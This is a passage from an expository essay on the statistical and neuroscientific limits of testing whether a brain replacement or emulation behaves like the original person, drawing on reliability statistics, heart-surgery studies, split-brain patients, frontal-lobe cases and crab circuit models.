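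The same reasoning works for a count of tests. Suppose the tester begins by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of n right answers in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a run of n right answers will continue for another m:

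(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 300 right answers, the chance that the next one will be right is 301/302, or 99.7 per cent. The chance that the next 300 will all be right is 301/601, just over half, and for the next 3,000 it is 9 per cent. At a hundred situations a day, the patient would meet 300 in three days and 3,000 in a month.

These figures are bleak partly because a uniform prior is pessimistic. Before the first test, the same tester would have put the chance of 300 right answers in a row at only one in 301, or about 0.3 per cent. The clean record raised her estimate for a run of that length to 50 per cent. Someone with good reasons to trust the device from the start would end up much more confident. Littlewood and Strigini think that very high confidence has to come mostly from such reasons. In one of their examples, an observer who has tested a program for a thousand hours can conclude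 that it has an even chance of running for a million hours only if she more or less believed it already.

A good record with earlier patients would be one reason for trust. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method of building software that has succeeded every time so far, and use the formula with m equal to 1. If a clinic's first ten operations all succeeded, the formula gives the eleventh an 11/12 chance of success, which leaves a one in twelve chance of failure. Even this assumes that the clinic knows the first ten succeeded and that the eleventh patient resembles them in everything that matters.

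Repairing each fault as it appears helps less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose programmers corrected faults throughout testing. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so the remaining faults seldom cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also create a new fault, in which case the tests that the system passed before the repair are no longer good evidence.

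Safety authorities have taken account of these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite a guideline for British nuclear power stations under which assessors were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A patient who answered one question a minute for eight hours a day would need about two months to finish them. An emulation could answer much faster, but somebody would still have to know the right answers.

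### Which situations, and who judges

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that each test has an independent chance of detecting the change. Suppose a battery has 300 questions in thirty groups of ten, and the questions in each group are so similar that a change would affect either all ten or none. The tester then has only thirty independent chances to find the change. If it affects one group in a thousand, she will miss it 97 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent if all 300 questions were independent.

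Testing can also be more efficient when the tester chooses questions based on earlier answers. Shieber notes that a judge who asks follow-up questions may make far fewer errors than his formula allows. A technician who knew that the scan was poor in one region of the brain would do better to test the abilities that depend on that region than to keep sampling at random. But if she was wrong about where the damage was, she would learn little about the rest of the brain from those questions.

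Deciding what the tester should sample from is harder. Shieber assumes that every possible sequence of remarks is equally likely, but real conversations are not like that. Littlewood and Strigini insist that tests must resemble real use, because the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and nobody knows how to work out its reliability at one site from tests done at another. A change in a patient might affect one in 10,000 of the situations a clinic stages but one in 100 of those he meets at home. Three hundred tests at the clinic would miss it 97 per cent of the time, though it would appear at home about once a day.

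A clinic could get a fair sample by scanning the patient without harming him and then recording his life for a year. It could pick moments from the recording at random, put the emulation in the same scenes, and check its responses against what he did. But the emulation would need the memories he had formed between the scan and each chosen moment, or it would be responding to a different situation. The test would also miss any kind of event that didn't occur that year.

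Even a fair sample of someone's life would give little weight to moments that are rare and important. A father may see his child in serious danger only once or twice, but his family would care more about what he did then than about what he said at breakfast. Three hundred tests from ordinary days might not include a single emergency, so the clinic could draw a separate random sample from emergencies. If three hundred such tests found no change, the clinic could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a change that affected more than one emergency in a hundred.

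The calculations so far also assume that the judge notices every wrong answer, but people are easily fooled. Block describes a simple program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitates a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a judge in Turing's test is harder to deceive because she knows that one of the two parties is a machine and is trying to find out which.

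Suspicion alone would not be enough in the clinic, because the patient may give sensible answers that he would never have given before. If he used to find his brother's jokes tiresome and now enjoys them, a stranger would see nothing odd.

The formula can also account for wrong answers the judge fails to recognise. If she recognises a wrong answer with probability d, then each test reveals the change with probability pd, and n tests all miss it with probability (1 − pd)ⁿ. Suppose the change affects one situation in a thousand and she recognises one wrong answer in ten. Three hundred tests then all miss it 97 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of detecting it requires about 30,000 tests. If nobody but the original knew the right answer, d is zero and no number of tests will reveal the change.

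If the patient's family sees only the clinic's file, it has less reason to be convinced than the person who ran the test. Shieber explains that the record of an interactive proof convinces only the person who asked the questions, because only she knows that she chose them at random and kept them secret. Anyone can write out a perfect record without having the ability being tested. He compares this to the "cooked demo", in which a demonstrator asks a program only the questions he knows it can handle. An honest clinic could produce a similarly misleading record if it had tuned the device on the same 300 questions before the operation. Relatives who wanted to check would have to ask their own questions.

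### Situations that never arise

Some changes are so rare that they may never show, in tests or in life. A person who meets a hundred situations a day will meet about 1.5 million in forty years. A change that affects one situation in 100 million would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of appearing in that time. If it never appears, the patient will say and do what the original would have said and done in his place for the rest of his life, and it is not obvious that the change matters.

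Before the operation, a rare change matters at least as a risk, because nobody knows which situations the patient will face. One patient may accept a 1.5 per cent chance of facing a situation that reveals the change, depending on what it would make him do. A clinic that gave the same device to 100,000 people should expect about 1,450 of them to face such a situation.

With hindsight, the case is less clear. A man who lost his Greek in the operation has still lost an ability, even if he never needed it again. Similarly, people would usually consider someone corrupt if he would have taken a bribe, even if he was never offered one. Block includes this idea in the definition of intelligence that he attacks, which requires sensible replies to whatever the judge might have said as well as to what she did say. If a mind consists partly of what a person would do, then a change in how he would act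 in situations that never arise is a change in his mind, though perhaps a very small one.

Some of these changes would also affect a patient's thoughts without affecting his behaviour. The patient who came to hate Sarah might never see her again or have reason to mention her. He could still think about her every evening, and differently than he would have before the operation. The clinic would count only meetings and conversations as situations, so it would class this change with the ones that never have any effect.

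A patient who disregards every difference that his life will never bring out would have to accept far more than a dormant fault. For example, a device could have no senses or memory and contain only a long list of words and movements that, by coincidence, fits every situation he will meet for the rest of his life. It would behave differently from the original only in situations that never arise, as would a device with a lock whose combination nobody ever enters. His friends would never see any difference, but nothing in the device with the list would perceive them or decide what to say to them, whereas the lock would leave the rest of his mind working.

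## Small changes hidden by a person's normal variation

A small change may affect a patient's behaviour in every situation without ever producing a plainly wrong answer, whereas a rare change produces one in a few situations. After the operation, he might be a little slower, more forgetful or quicker to lose his temper. His family could see this every day and still blame poor sleep, because he sometimes slept badly before the operation too.

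People do not always respond to the same situation in the same way, so a faithful replacement shouldn't either. Suppose a man who is offered tea or coffee takes tea seven times in ten, with no pattern to his choices. A clinic records many of these choices, then makes the same offers to two devices. One takes tea seven times in ten, also with no pattern, and the other always takes tea. The first device matches the man's recorded choices 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and the second 70 per cent, so a clinic that picked the device with the higher score would pick the wrong one. It should instead compare each score with how often the man would match his own record if he went through the offers again, which is also 58 per cent.

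The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) argues in *Faithful simulation* that the brain is almost certainly a chaotic system, in which tiny disturbances grow, so no simulation can be expected to do exactly what the brain would have done. Someone then has to decide which differences are acceptable.

### How far a score moves by itself

Psychologists often need to know whether one person has changed, but everybody's test scores vary from one sitting to the next, so they start with the test's reliability. A group of people take the test twice, with nothing in between that should change them, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is the test-retest reliability, r. The first scores predict the second perfectly if r is 1 and not at all if r is 0.

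Classical test theory treats each score as a true score plus an error that differs from one sitting to the next. The spread of a group's scores, measured by the standard deviation (SD), therefore comes partly from real differences between people and partly from error. If the errors at the two sittings are independent, the correlation between the two sets of scores, r, is the share of the variance (SD²) that comes from real differences. The rest, 1 − r, comes from error, so the typical error in a single score is SD × √(1 − r).

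A comparison between two scores contains two of these errors. Their variances add up, which multiplies the typical error by √2. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, divide the change in a person's score by the result to get the reliable change index:

(score after − score before) / (SD × √2 × √(1 − r))

They wanted the index for psychotherapy, where a treated group's average can improve without showing which clients got better. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an unchanged person's index will fall outside ±1.96 only 5 per cent of the time.

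On a test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.90, the typical error in the difference between two scores is 15 × 1.414 × 0.316, or about 6.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 13 points. A patient who scored 100 before his operation could therefore score anything from 87 to 113 afterwards without giving the clinic good reason to think he had changed.

A result inside the limits is no good reason to think a patient unchanged, and Blampied, in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, calls such a result "indeterminate". A patient who had really lost 5 points would fall outside the limits only about 11 per cent of the time. Even a real loss of 13 points, which is right at the limit, would be missed about half the time, because error is as likely to raise his second score as to lower it.

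Some tests used in clinics have a reliability far below 0.90. *Diagnosis of Sports-Related Concussion Using Symptom Report or Standardized Assessment of Concussion* reports a reliability of 0.29 for a short test of orientation, memory and concentration, with a median of 198 days between sittings. On a scale with an SD of 15, a score on such a test would have to move by 35 points to count as a reliable change. *Test-Retest Reliability and Interpretation of Common Concussion Assessment Tools* also finds that commonly used concussion tests are not reliable enough over one or two years.

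### More sittings, and the effect of practice

Testing the patient several times reduces the error. If he takes the test k times before the operation and m times after it, and the clinic compares the two averages, then √(1/k + 1/m) replaces √2 in the formula. Taking the test four times before and four times after lowers the limit from about 13 points to 6.6, and sixteen times before and after lowers it to 3.3. The table gives the chance that the clinic would detect a real loss with the test described above.

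| Real loss | 1 sitting before, 1 after | 4 before, 4 after | 16 before, 16 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 11% | 32% | 85% |
| 10 points | 32% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 20 points | 85% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Reducing the limit to a single point would take about 173 sittings before the replacement and another 173 after it. The calculation assumes that errors at different sittings are independent. If the patient did all sixteen baseline sittings in a week when he had flu, the scores would share much of the same error, and averaging would not remove it.

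An emulation could take the test thousands of times, starting each run from the same saved state to avoid practice effects. But if the original had taken it only once, the error in his single score would keep the smallest detectable change at about 9 points or more. The clinic would do better to focus on getting an accurate baseline while it could still test the original.

A long baseline would also let a clinic measure its patient's own variation and check whether the replacement varied as much as he did. Blampied points out that a test's typical error depends on who takes the test and in what circumstances. A clinic that took its SD and reliability from a published study would therefore be assuming that its patient varied as much as the people in that study. Even with twenty sittings on each side, the replacement's scores would have to be spread about 1.6 times as widely as the original's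 before the difference passed the same 95 per cent standard.

Taking a test repeatedly changes the score. In *Practice Effect of Repeated Cognitive Tests Among Older Adults*, 502 people took a set of cognitive tests twice, and their total score rose by an average of 3.9 points. Their immediate memory score rose by 7.6, while their score for judging and copying shapes hardly changed. These gains are called practice effects. A patient whose memory score was the same before and after an operation would be nearly eight points short of the usual gain, but a clinic that looked only at his two scores would see no decline.

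Testers usually correct for practice by testing people who have not had the operation, at the same interval, and subtracting their average gain. But individual changes vary widely. Among the 502, the change in total score ranged from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 38. And if a patient does not improve with practice, the tester can't tell from two scores whether the patient has lost some of the tested ability or has become worse at learning, either of which would be worth detecting in a replaced patient.

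### Many tests at once

A battery usually contains many tests, and each one gives an unchanged patient another chance to look changed. If he takes 20 independent tests, his chance of staying within the 95 per cent limits on all of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. A clinic that treated any result outside the limits as a fault would therefore reject about 64 per cent of its perfect replacements.

The clinic could widen the limits. If it ignored any difference smaller than about 20 points, an unchanged patient would have only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on the whole battery. But the wider limits would catch a real loss of 13 points on one test only about one time in seven, while the narrower limits would catch it about half the time. The clinic could instead keep the narrower limits and act only when a patient crosses them on three or more tests. An unchanged patient would do that about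 7.5 per cent of the time. However, a patient who had lost only his memory for faces might do badly on just one test, and he would usually pass under this rule.

Averaging the tests works much better than checking each one alone when a small loss is spread over every ability. Suppose the operation takes 5 points off all 20 abilities. Each test alone would reveal the loss only 11 per cent of the time, but the average of all 20 differences has a limit of about 3 points and would reveal it more than nine times in ten. A 20-point loss on a single test, however, would move that average by only one point. Averaging also wouldn't help much if the tests shared the same errors, since one bad night can lower all 20 scores.

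Yudkowsky describes a fault of this kind, spread across many synapses in an emulation. If some simulated synapses released slightly too much serotonin and others slightly too little, at random, the errors might matter no more than thermal noise. If all of them released slightly too much, the errors would add up, and he worries that this could turn the person into a psychopath. Each error might seem negligible when synapses are checked one at a time. A behavioural battery could detect the combined effect if it tested how the person treats others, not only memory and speed.

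### Decline after heart surgery

Hospitals face these choices when they look for mental decline after coronary artery bypass surgery. Mahanna, Blumenthal and colleagues (1996), in *Defining neuropsychological dysfunction after coronary artery bypass grafting*, tested 232 patients the day before surgery and again before discharge, at six weeks and six months. They applied five sets of criteria for decline to the same results.

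| When tested | Lowest rate of decline | Highest rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Before discharge | 15.3% | 66% |
| Six weeks | 1.1% | 34% |
| Six months | 3.4% | 19.4% |

The criteria also identified different patients as having declined, so two hospitals could have given the same man the same tests and disagreed about whether he had declined.

One common criterion counts a patient as worse if his score falls by at least one standard deviation. Collie, Darby and colleagues (2002) object in *Determining the extent of cognitive change after coronary surgery* that this ignores practice effects and measurement error. How strict the rule is depends on the test's reliability. An unchanged person would fall that far by chance only about 1 per cent of the time on a test with a reliability of 0.90, but 16 per cent of the time on one with a reliability of 0.50.

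They also object that it ignores regression to the mean. Someone who does unusually well on a test has probably had some luck, and is likely to do a little worse next time. If the group average is 100 and the reliability is 0.90, the best estimate of the true score of someone who scored 130 is 127 (0.9 × 130 + 0.1 × 100). We should therefore expect an unchanged person's score to fall by 3 points on a retest.

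Keizer, Hijman and colleagues (2005), in *The incidence of cognitive decline after (not) undergoing coronary artery bypass grafting*, tested 112 healthy volunteers who had no surgery, to see how often the usual definitions of cognitive decline raise false alarms. Under two such definitions, 14 to 28 per cent of the volunteers had "declined" three months later. When Keizer and colleagues allowed for the variation found in the volunteers, only 7.7 per cent of 281 bypass patients counted as having declined. Studies without a proper control group had reported 20 to 30 per cent.

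Correcting for measurement error and practice does not always lower the number of patients counted as having deficits. *Neuropsychologic changes after coronary artery bypass grafting* (Kneebone, Andrew and colleagues, 1998) reports tests of 50 patients before surgery and seven days after it, and uses results from 24 matched people who did not have surgery to make these corrections. On most of the 11 measures, the corrected method found more patients with deficits than the one-SD rule did. Practice can hide a loss of less than one SD, so a rule that ignores practice may miss real declines as well as report false ones.

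A clinic that replaced brains would need to test a similar control group of people who had not had the operation. It could then estimate how many of its patients had declined beyond what chance and practice would explain, but it would be much less sure which patients those were.

### A judge as capable as the builder

All of these methods rely on scores chosen in advance. A judge who could ask anything might notice a change that no score captured. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested, as a natural starting point, that a model of a system is adequate if it is hard to distinguish from the real system by its inputs and outputs. To define how hard, he imagined a modeller trying to fool an equally competent judge. Researchers already use such contests to train programs that generate realistic images and text.

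The standard handles normal variation well. The judge cannot reject a copy just for choosing coffee when the original chose tea, because the original might have chosen coffee on another day. She has to find a difference in the pattern of responses.

A judge trying to tell a copy from the original does better when she sees more scores. Suppose she knows that the original averages 100 on a test with a reliability of 0.90 and that the copy averages 95. From a single score, she can identify the source correctly at most about 70 per cent of the time. With ten scores from the same source, she can be right about 95 per cent of the time. Her ability is the same in both cases, so a clinic that used such a judge as its standard would have to specify how many scores she sees.

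It would also have to set a minimum level of ability, because a novice judge might accept a crude copy made by an equally capable novice builder.

Even a skilled judge can miss a change if she doesn't know the patient well. If she and the builder both learned about him from the same recordings, the builder has to guess at anything the recordings left out, and the judge can't check those guesses. The same can happen with language models that imitate individuals, when the judges know the person only from the writings used to train the model.

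A judge who is as capable as the builder can still have a harder task. Someone building a device with a six-digit lock chooses one combination, but the judge may have to try a million. Christiano says that the judge must be able to learn to detect the relevant differences. He thinks this is probably easy for a powerful judge if the difference is very important, but expects Yudkowsky to think it is much too hard to rely on. Christiano's view is plausible for changes that affect much of a person's behaviour, because the judge will have many chances to see them. But a change in what a father would do in an emergency could be just as important, and the judge might have no chance to see it.

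The judge might also tell the copy from the original by a difference that nobody cares about. If the original cleared his throat before speaking and the copy never does, she can tell them apart every time, but few people would call the operation a failure because of it. Yudkowsky similarly notes that one could describe a brain as computing whether the number of its synapse activations is odd or even, but nobody would want an emulation to preserve that. He calls a simulation adequate if using it gives nearly the same expected value as using the original, for whatever purpose people had in mind. People may have different purposes for the same patient, so a replacement that had lost an accountant's sense of humour might satisfy his firm but not his wife.

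## Brain changes that standard tests missed

Tests can miss a difference in a nervous system even when scientists know it is there. Surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain in some epileptic patients, and for about twenty years doctors found almost no ill effects. An accountant scored far above average on intelligence tests after an operation on his frontal lobes, but his career and marriage failed. Crabs whose nerve cells differ several-fold in their electrical properties produce nearly the same stomach rhythm. Researchers eventually found tests that revealed each of these differences.

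### Cutting the brain's main connection

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of nerve fibres between the left and right hemispheres. Surgeons cut all or part of it to control severe epilepsy when other treatments have failed. In the 1940s, A. J. Akelaitis and his co-workers gave a wide variety of tests to more than two dozen of these patients. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph Bogen review the results in *Interhemispheric relationships* (1969). Akelaitis found no consistent neurological or psychological fault that he could reliably attribute to the cut. Neurologists concluded that any deficits in these patients came from other brain damage, but they could not explain why such a large and central structure seemed to do so little.

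Sperry studied the puzzle in cats and monkeys. According to *A little history goes a long way*, a 2020 history of consciousness research, animals with a divided corpus callosum also seemed rather ordinary, so his group designed tasks to test what the callosum might do. Each eye normally sends signals to both hemispheres, so the researchers also cut the place where the optic nerves cross, leaving each eye connected to only one hemisphere. They trained an animal with one eye covered, then moved the cover to the other eye and tested it again. An animal with an intact callosum could still do the task, but one with a divided callosum had to learn it from the beginning.

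In *Some functional effects of sectioning the cerebral commissures in man* (1962), Gazzaniga, Bogen and Sperry contrasted these animal results with the apparent lack of deficits in human patients. They had begun to test a 48-year-old war veteran whose surgeons had recently cut the whole corpus callosum and two smaller connections. His early results tended to agree with the animal studies.

Researchers can run such a test on a person without cutting the optic nerves. When someone looks straight ahead, what they see on the left goes to the right hemisphere, and what they see on the right goes to the left. The tester flashes a picture on one side, too briefly for the eyes to turn towards it. The left hemisphere controls the right hand and, in most people, speech, while the right hemisphere controls the left hand. A patient shown a picture of a spoon on the left may therefore say that he saw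 nothing, yet pick out a spoon with his left hand. Joe, a well-known patient, saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but could not say why.

An ordinary examination gives both hemispheres the same information, because the patient looks around freely, handles things with both hands and hears every question with both ears. In his Nobel lecture, *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres*, Sperry (1981) said that after six months to a year of recovery, a split-brain patient would usually go undetected in a conversation or even a complete routine medical examination. These patients also report feeling unchanged.

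Akelaitis published a study in 1941 that tested the two halves of the visual field separately, but this was not enough to reveal the changes. The later researchers also controlled whether the patient answered in speech or with the left or right hand, and they knew from the animal work what sort of failure to look for.

### How divided these patients are

Early results suggested that the operation left two separate minds in one head. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) sets out what researchers who disagree about this all accept. Most patients cannot say whether two pictures match if one is on the left and the other on the right. But every patient tested so far can report, in speech or with either hand, whether something has appeared anywhere in view and where it is. Some who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they could not identify what was there.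 Patients can also judge whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet if extended.

In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported a patient who matched pictures better when they appeared on the left. He did just as well whether he responded with his left hand, with his right hand or by speaking, although the classical account predicts that he would show this advantage only with his left hand. His responses therefore seemed more unified than his perception.

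De Haan and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the unity that remains after surgery. Surgeons leave deeper brain connections intact, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. The hemispheres may also cue each other through behaviour. A slight eye or face movement that the tester doesn't see could carry information about what one hemisphere has received. Such cueing complicates tests of whether the hemispheres are divided, because a patient with years of practice could appear undivided by using cues the tester doesn't know about.

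The newest study of such patients supports the classical account, with one exception. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three patients, NR, TJ and LJ, whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum, and a fourth, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the other. In the other two, patients had to name an object by feeling it, and count fingers held up on one side while looking straight ahead.

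| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a touch, same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locate a touch, other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Count fingers on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
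| Count fingers on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |

TJ's results on touch are hard to explain in any other way. She located every touch when she answered with the hand that was touched, so she could feel the touch and understood the task. When she had to answer with the other hand, she scored below the seven or eight expected from guessing. She insisted that she felt nothing when the experimenter put an object in her left hand, although she could locate every touch on that hand.

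Other entries in the table are weaker. Bekir and colleagues classed a patient as disconnected on a task if he beat guessing when the input and the answer involved the same hemisphere but did not clearly beat it when they involved different ones. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand. Someone guessing with a one in five chance of being right each time would name at least three correctly 5.8 per cent of the time. This is just above the usual 5 per cent limit, so NR counted as no better than chance, while BT, who named four, counted as normal. NR's score is consistent with guessing, but it is not good evidence that he guessed.

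Bekir and colleagues see no sign of unified responses in the three fully divided patients, and they suspect that cueing explains Pinto's result. But their finger-counting task required a spoken answer, so it did not repeat his comparison between speech and the two hands. The touch results show that information about a touch did not cross from one side to the other, but some visual information could still cross more easily.

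BT passed all the tasks, although the researchers had predicted that he would pass the visual ones and fail those that depend on touch. They expected this because anatomists think that the back of the corpus callosum mainly carries visual information. Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, used brain imaging on the same group of patients and found that such a small remnant can keep the activity of the hemispheres fully integrated.

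Bekir and colleagues first tested BT nearly six years after his operation. Some earlier patients with a similar remnant had shown selective faults within six months of surgery, so BT's brain may have reorganised over the years, but nobody tested him early enough to tell. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks may not have been sensitive to whatever the front of the corpus callosum does, so BT may have lost something that no one yet knows how to test. Some of Akelaitis's patients also had only partial cuts, which may help to explain why he found no consistent deficit.

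None of these results settles whether a divided patient has one stream of experience or two. De Haan and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient and suggested a test in which a patient silently picks one of four options and signals the choice by imagining a particular activity. A scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres kept choosing differently, it would be hard to maintain that a single mind was deciding. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, published in May 2026, proposes that two overlapping conscious processes only appear to be one.

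### An accountant with a high IQ

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the patient E.V.R. in 1985. He had been a successful accountant, happily married with two children, and a leader in his community before surgeons removed a large tumour from beneath his frontal lobes. The 2026 paper *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* reports that the operation damaged the lower and inner parts of both lobes, and that his personality changed profoundly.

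E.V.R. went through two divorces in two years and drifted from job to job. He went bankrupt after joining a risky business venture with a partner of doubtful reputation. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, he could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant. Yet his IQ was over 130, and his memory was above average. He also scored well on tests of executive function, the ability to plan and control one's actions. One was verbal fluency, in which a person produces as many words of a certain kind as possible in a short time.

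Unlike the effects of split-brain surgery, this change was obvious to the people around the patient, but examiners had trouble finding it. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, a scoping review, discusses why. A formal test usually has clear rules and a definite task, so the patient does not have to decide what is worth doing or when to stop comparing the possibilities. Some patients with frontal-lobe damage can describe a sensible plan in the examiner's office but then fail to carry it out at home.

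A clinic that relied on recorded answers could make the same mistake. If it asked E.V.R. whether to trust a disreputable business partner with his savings, he might well give the same answer as before the operation. More questions of this kind would not help much, because he could still talk sensibly about decisions even though he made them badly.

### Four decks of cards

In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues published a gambling task meant to reproduce the uncertainty of such decisions. The player starts with a loan of 2,000 dollars in play money and draws cards one at a time from any of four decks, trying to win as much as possible. Every card pays something, but some also carry a fine. The player does not know how the decks differ or that the game will end after 100 cards.

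| Decks | Pay per card | Pay over ten cards | Fines over ten cards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,000 | $1,250 | $250 lost |
| C and D | $50 | $500 | $250 | $250 won |

Decks A and C spread their fines over several cards, while B and D each have one large fine in every ten cards. Most healthy players first sample all four decks, then gradually move towards C and D. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, a 2025 review, reports that patients with damage like E.V.R.'s consistently chose poorly, even after repeated losses.

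Bechara and colleagues considered whether the patients were unusually attracted by rewards, indifferent to losses, or insensitive to future consequences of either kind. A reversed version of the task, with immediate losses and later rewards, helped to separate these possibilities. Its good decks had heavier losses but even larger rewards, so a person who chased rewards or ignored losses should have done well. Healthy players learned to prefer the good decks, but the patients again favoured the bad ones, as they would if future consequences had little influence on them.

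Other researchers have questioned this interpretation. In the original task, the bad decks carry no fines at first, so players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported in 2005 that patients with this kind of damage did as well as healthy people when the cards were reordered so that the fines appeared early. The patients may therefore have had trouble giving up a preference for decks that had begun to lose them money. The task can detect the damage under either explanation, but a clinic would need to know which is right to predict what the patient would do outside the laboratory.

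A poor score on the gambling task is also weaker evidence than it first seemed, since many healthy players like deck B, whose fines are large but rare. A normal score isn't reliable either. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* (2022) compares a patient called E.L. with Gage, the railway worker who survived an iron bar through his head in 1848. An object had pierced E.L.'s frontal lobe on one side, and researchers tested him over eight years. He had trouble making decisions, but the gambling task, a well-known card-sorting test and other standard tests all failed to detect it.

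When E.L. did one task at a time, other activity in his brain compensated for the damage. The researchers exposed this compensation by making him do several things at once and by stimulating his brain with magnetic pulses. Both are perturbation tests, which push a system outside its normal conditions to reveal hidden differences. Neuroscientists have studied this kind of test most thoroughly in crabs.

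### Crabs with the same rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about thirty neurons that moves the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron (PD, LP and PY) fire in turn. The rhythm continues when researchers remove the ganglion from the animal and keep it in a dish.

Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated this circuit in 2004 using a three-cell model. They ran more than 20 million versions, varying the strength of the connections and the properties of the neurons, including their conductances, which measure how easily current flows through different channels in a cell's membrane. About 450,000 versions, or just over 2 per cent, produced rhythms within the range recorded from real lobsters, and some with very different settings had almost indistinguishable rhythms. A test that checked only whether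 the rhythm fell within this range would therefore reject about 98 per cent of the versions but still accept 450,000 different circuits.

Larger models give the same result. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) reports that vastly different conductances can again produce similar activity in a version with 31 adjustable parameters. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of simplified model circuits that all fired in the same order and with similar timing, even though seven of their fifteen parameters spread over more than 94 per cent of the permitted range.

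Real crabs differ in this way too. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the properties that matter to the circuit vary two- to six-fold between animals. A recording of the normal rhythm would not show which animal had which values.

Marder's group wanted to know whether animals with such different circuits would cope equally well with a change in their surroundings. In *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, she explains that they looked for a disturbance that would affect every part of the circuit at once. They chose temperature because wild crabs experience large temperature swings and because warming changes how every protein works.

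Warming can reveal differences between circuits that looked alike. As an invented example, suppose a cell needs its inward current to exceed its outward current by about 1 unit. One cell has an inward current of 3 and an outward current of 2, while another has 10 and 9. Each 10°C rise multiplies the inward current by 1.5 and the outward current by 1.6, so after one such rise the difference is 1.3 in the first cell and 0.6 in the second.

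| Warming | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 − 2 = 1 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| 10°C | 4.5 − 3.2 = 1.3 | 15 − 14.4 = 0.6 |
| 20°C | 6.75 − 5.12 = 1.63 | 22.5 − 23.04 = −0.54 |

At the starting temperature, the difference between the currents is the same in both cells. But the second cell depends on a close balance between two large currents, so a small mismatch in how they respond to heat eventually stops it from working.

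The real circuit tolerates moderate warming well. *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern* (2010) reports measurements of its rhythm between 7°C and 23°C. The rhythm becomes two or three times faster over a 15°C rise, but the neurons keep firing in the same order and at nearly the same points in each cycle. At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes", as Marder, Haddad and colleagues describe in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (2015). Marder found that these crashes reveal differences between animals that are hidden during normal activity.

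Acidity works in a similar way. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly* (Haley, Hampton and Marder, 2018) tested the stomach circuit and the circuit that drives the heart at pH values from 5.5, which is acidic, to 10.4, which is strongly alkaline. Both rhythms generally survived between 6.1 and 8.8, but the animals varied greatly in their sensitivity. The heart circuit held up better in acid and the stomach circuit in alkali. Marder's group has also raised potassium levels around the neurons, which alters the voltage across their membranes. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* (2019) found that in living crabs the heart withstood high temperatures better than the stomach rhythm did.

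Modelling suggests that a copy fitted under one set of conditions could easily fail under another. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (2020) describes 36 model circuits with suitable rhythms at 10°C. To keep those rhythms as the temperature rose, the researchers also had to find, for each circuit, 24 numbers that set how strongly its parts responded to heat. They considered it virtually impossible to find working values at random, so they used a search program. If the makers of an emulation fitted it to recordings at normal body temperature and guessed how the patient's neurons respond to heat, it might therefore match him at that temperature but fail when he had a fever.

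A clinic could not use these tests on patients exactly as Marder's group used them on crabs. Moderate disturbances often leave the rhythm intact, and the extreme ones that reveal differences between the animals would be dangerous to a person. A fever of any severity could be simulated in an emulation if the model included the effects of temperature, but the clinic would have no record of the original brain under the same conditions. A crash also does not show which part of a circuit is different. The crabs are all healthy, so a difference between two of them is not necessarily a fault in either.

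### Why these tests worked

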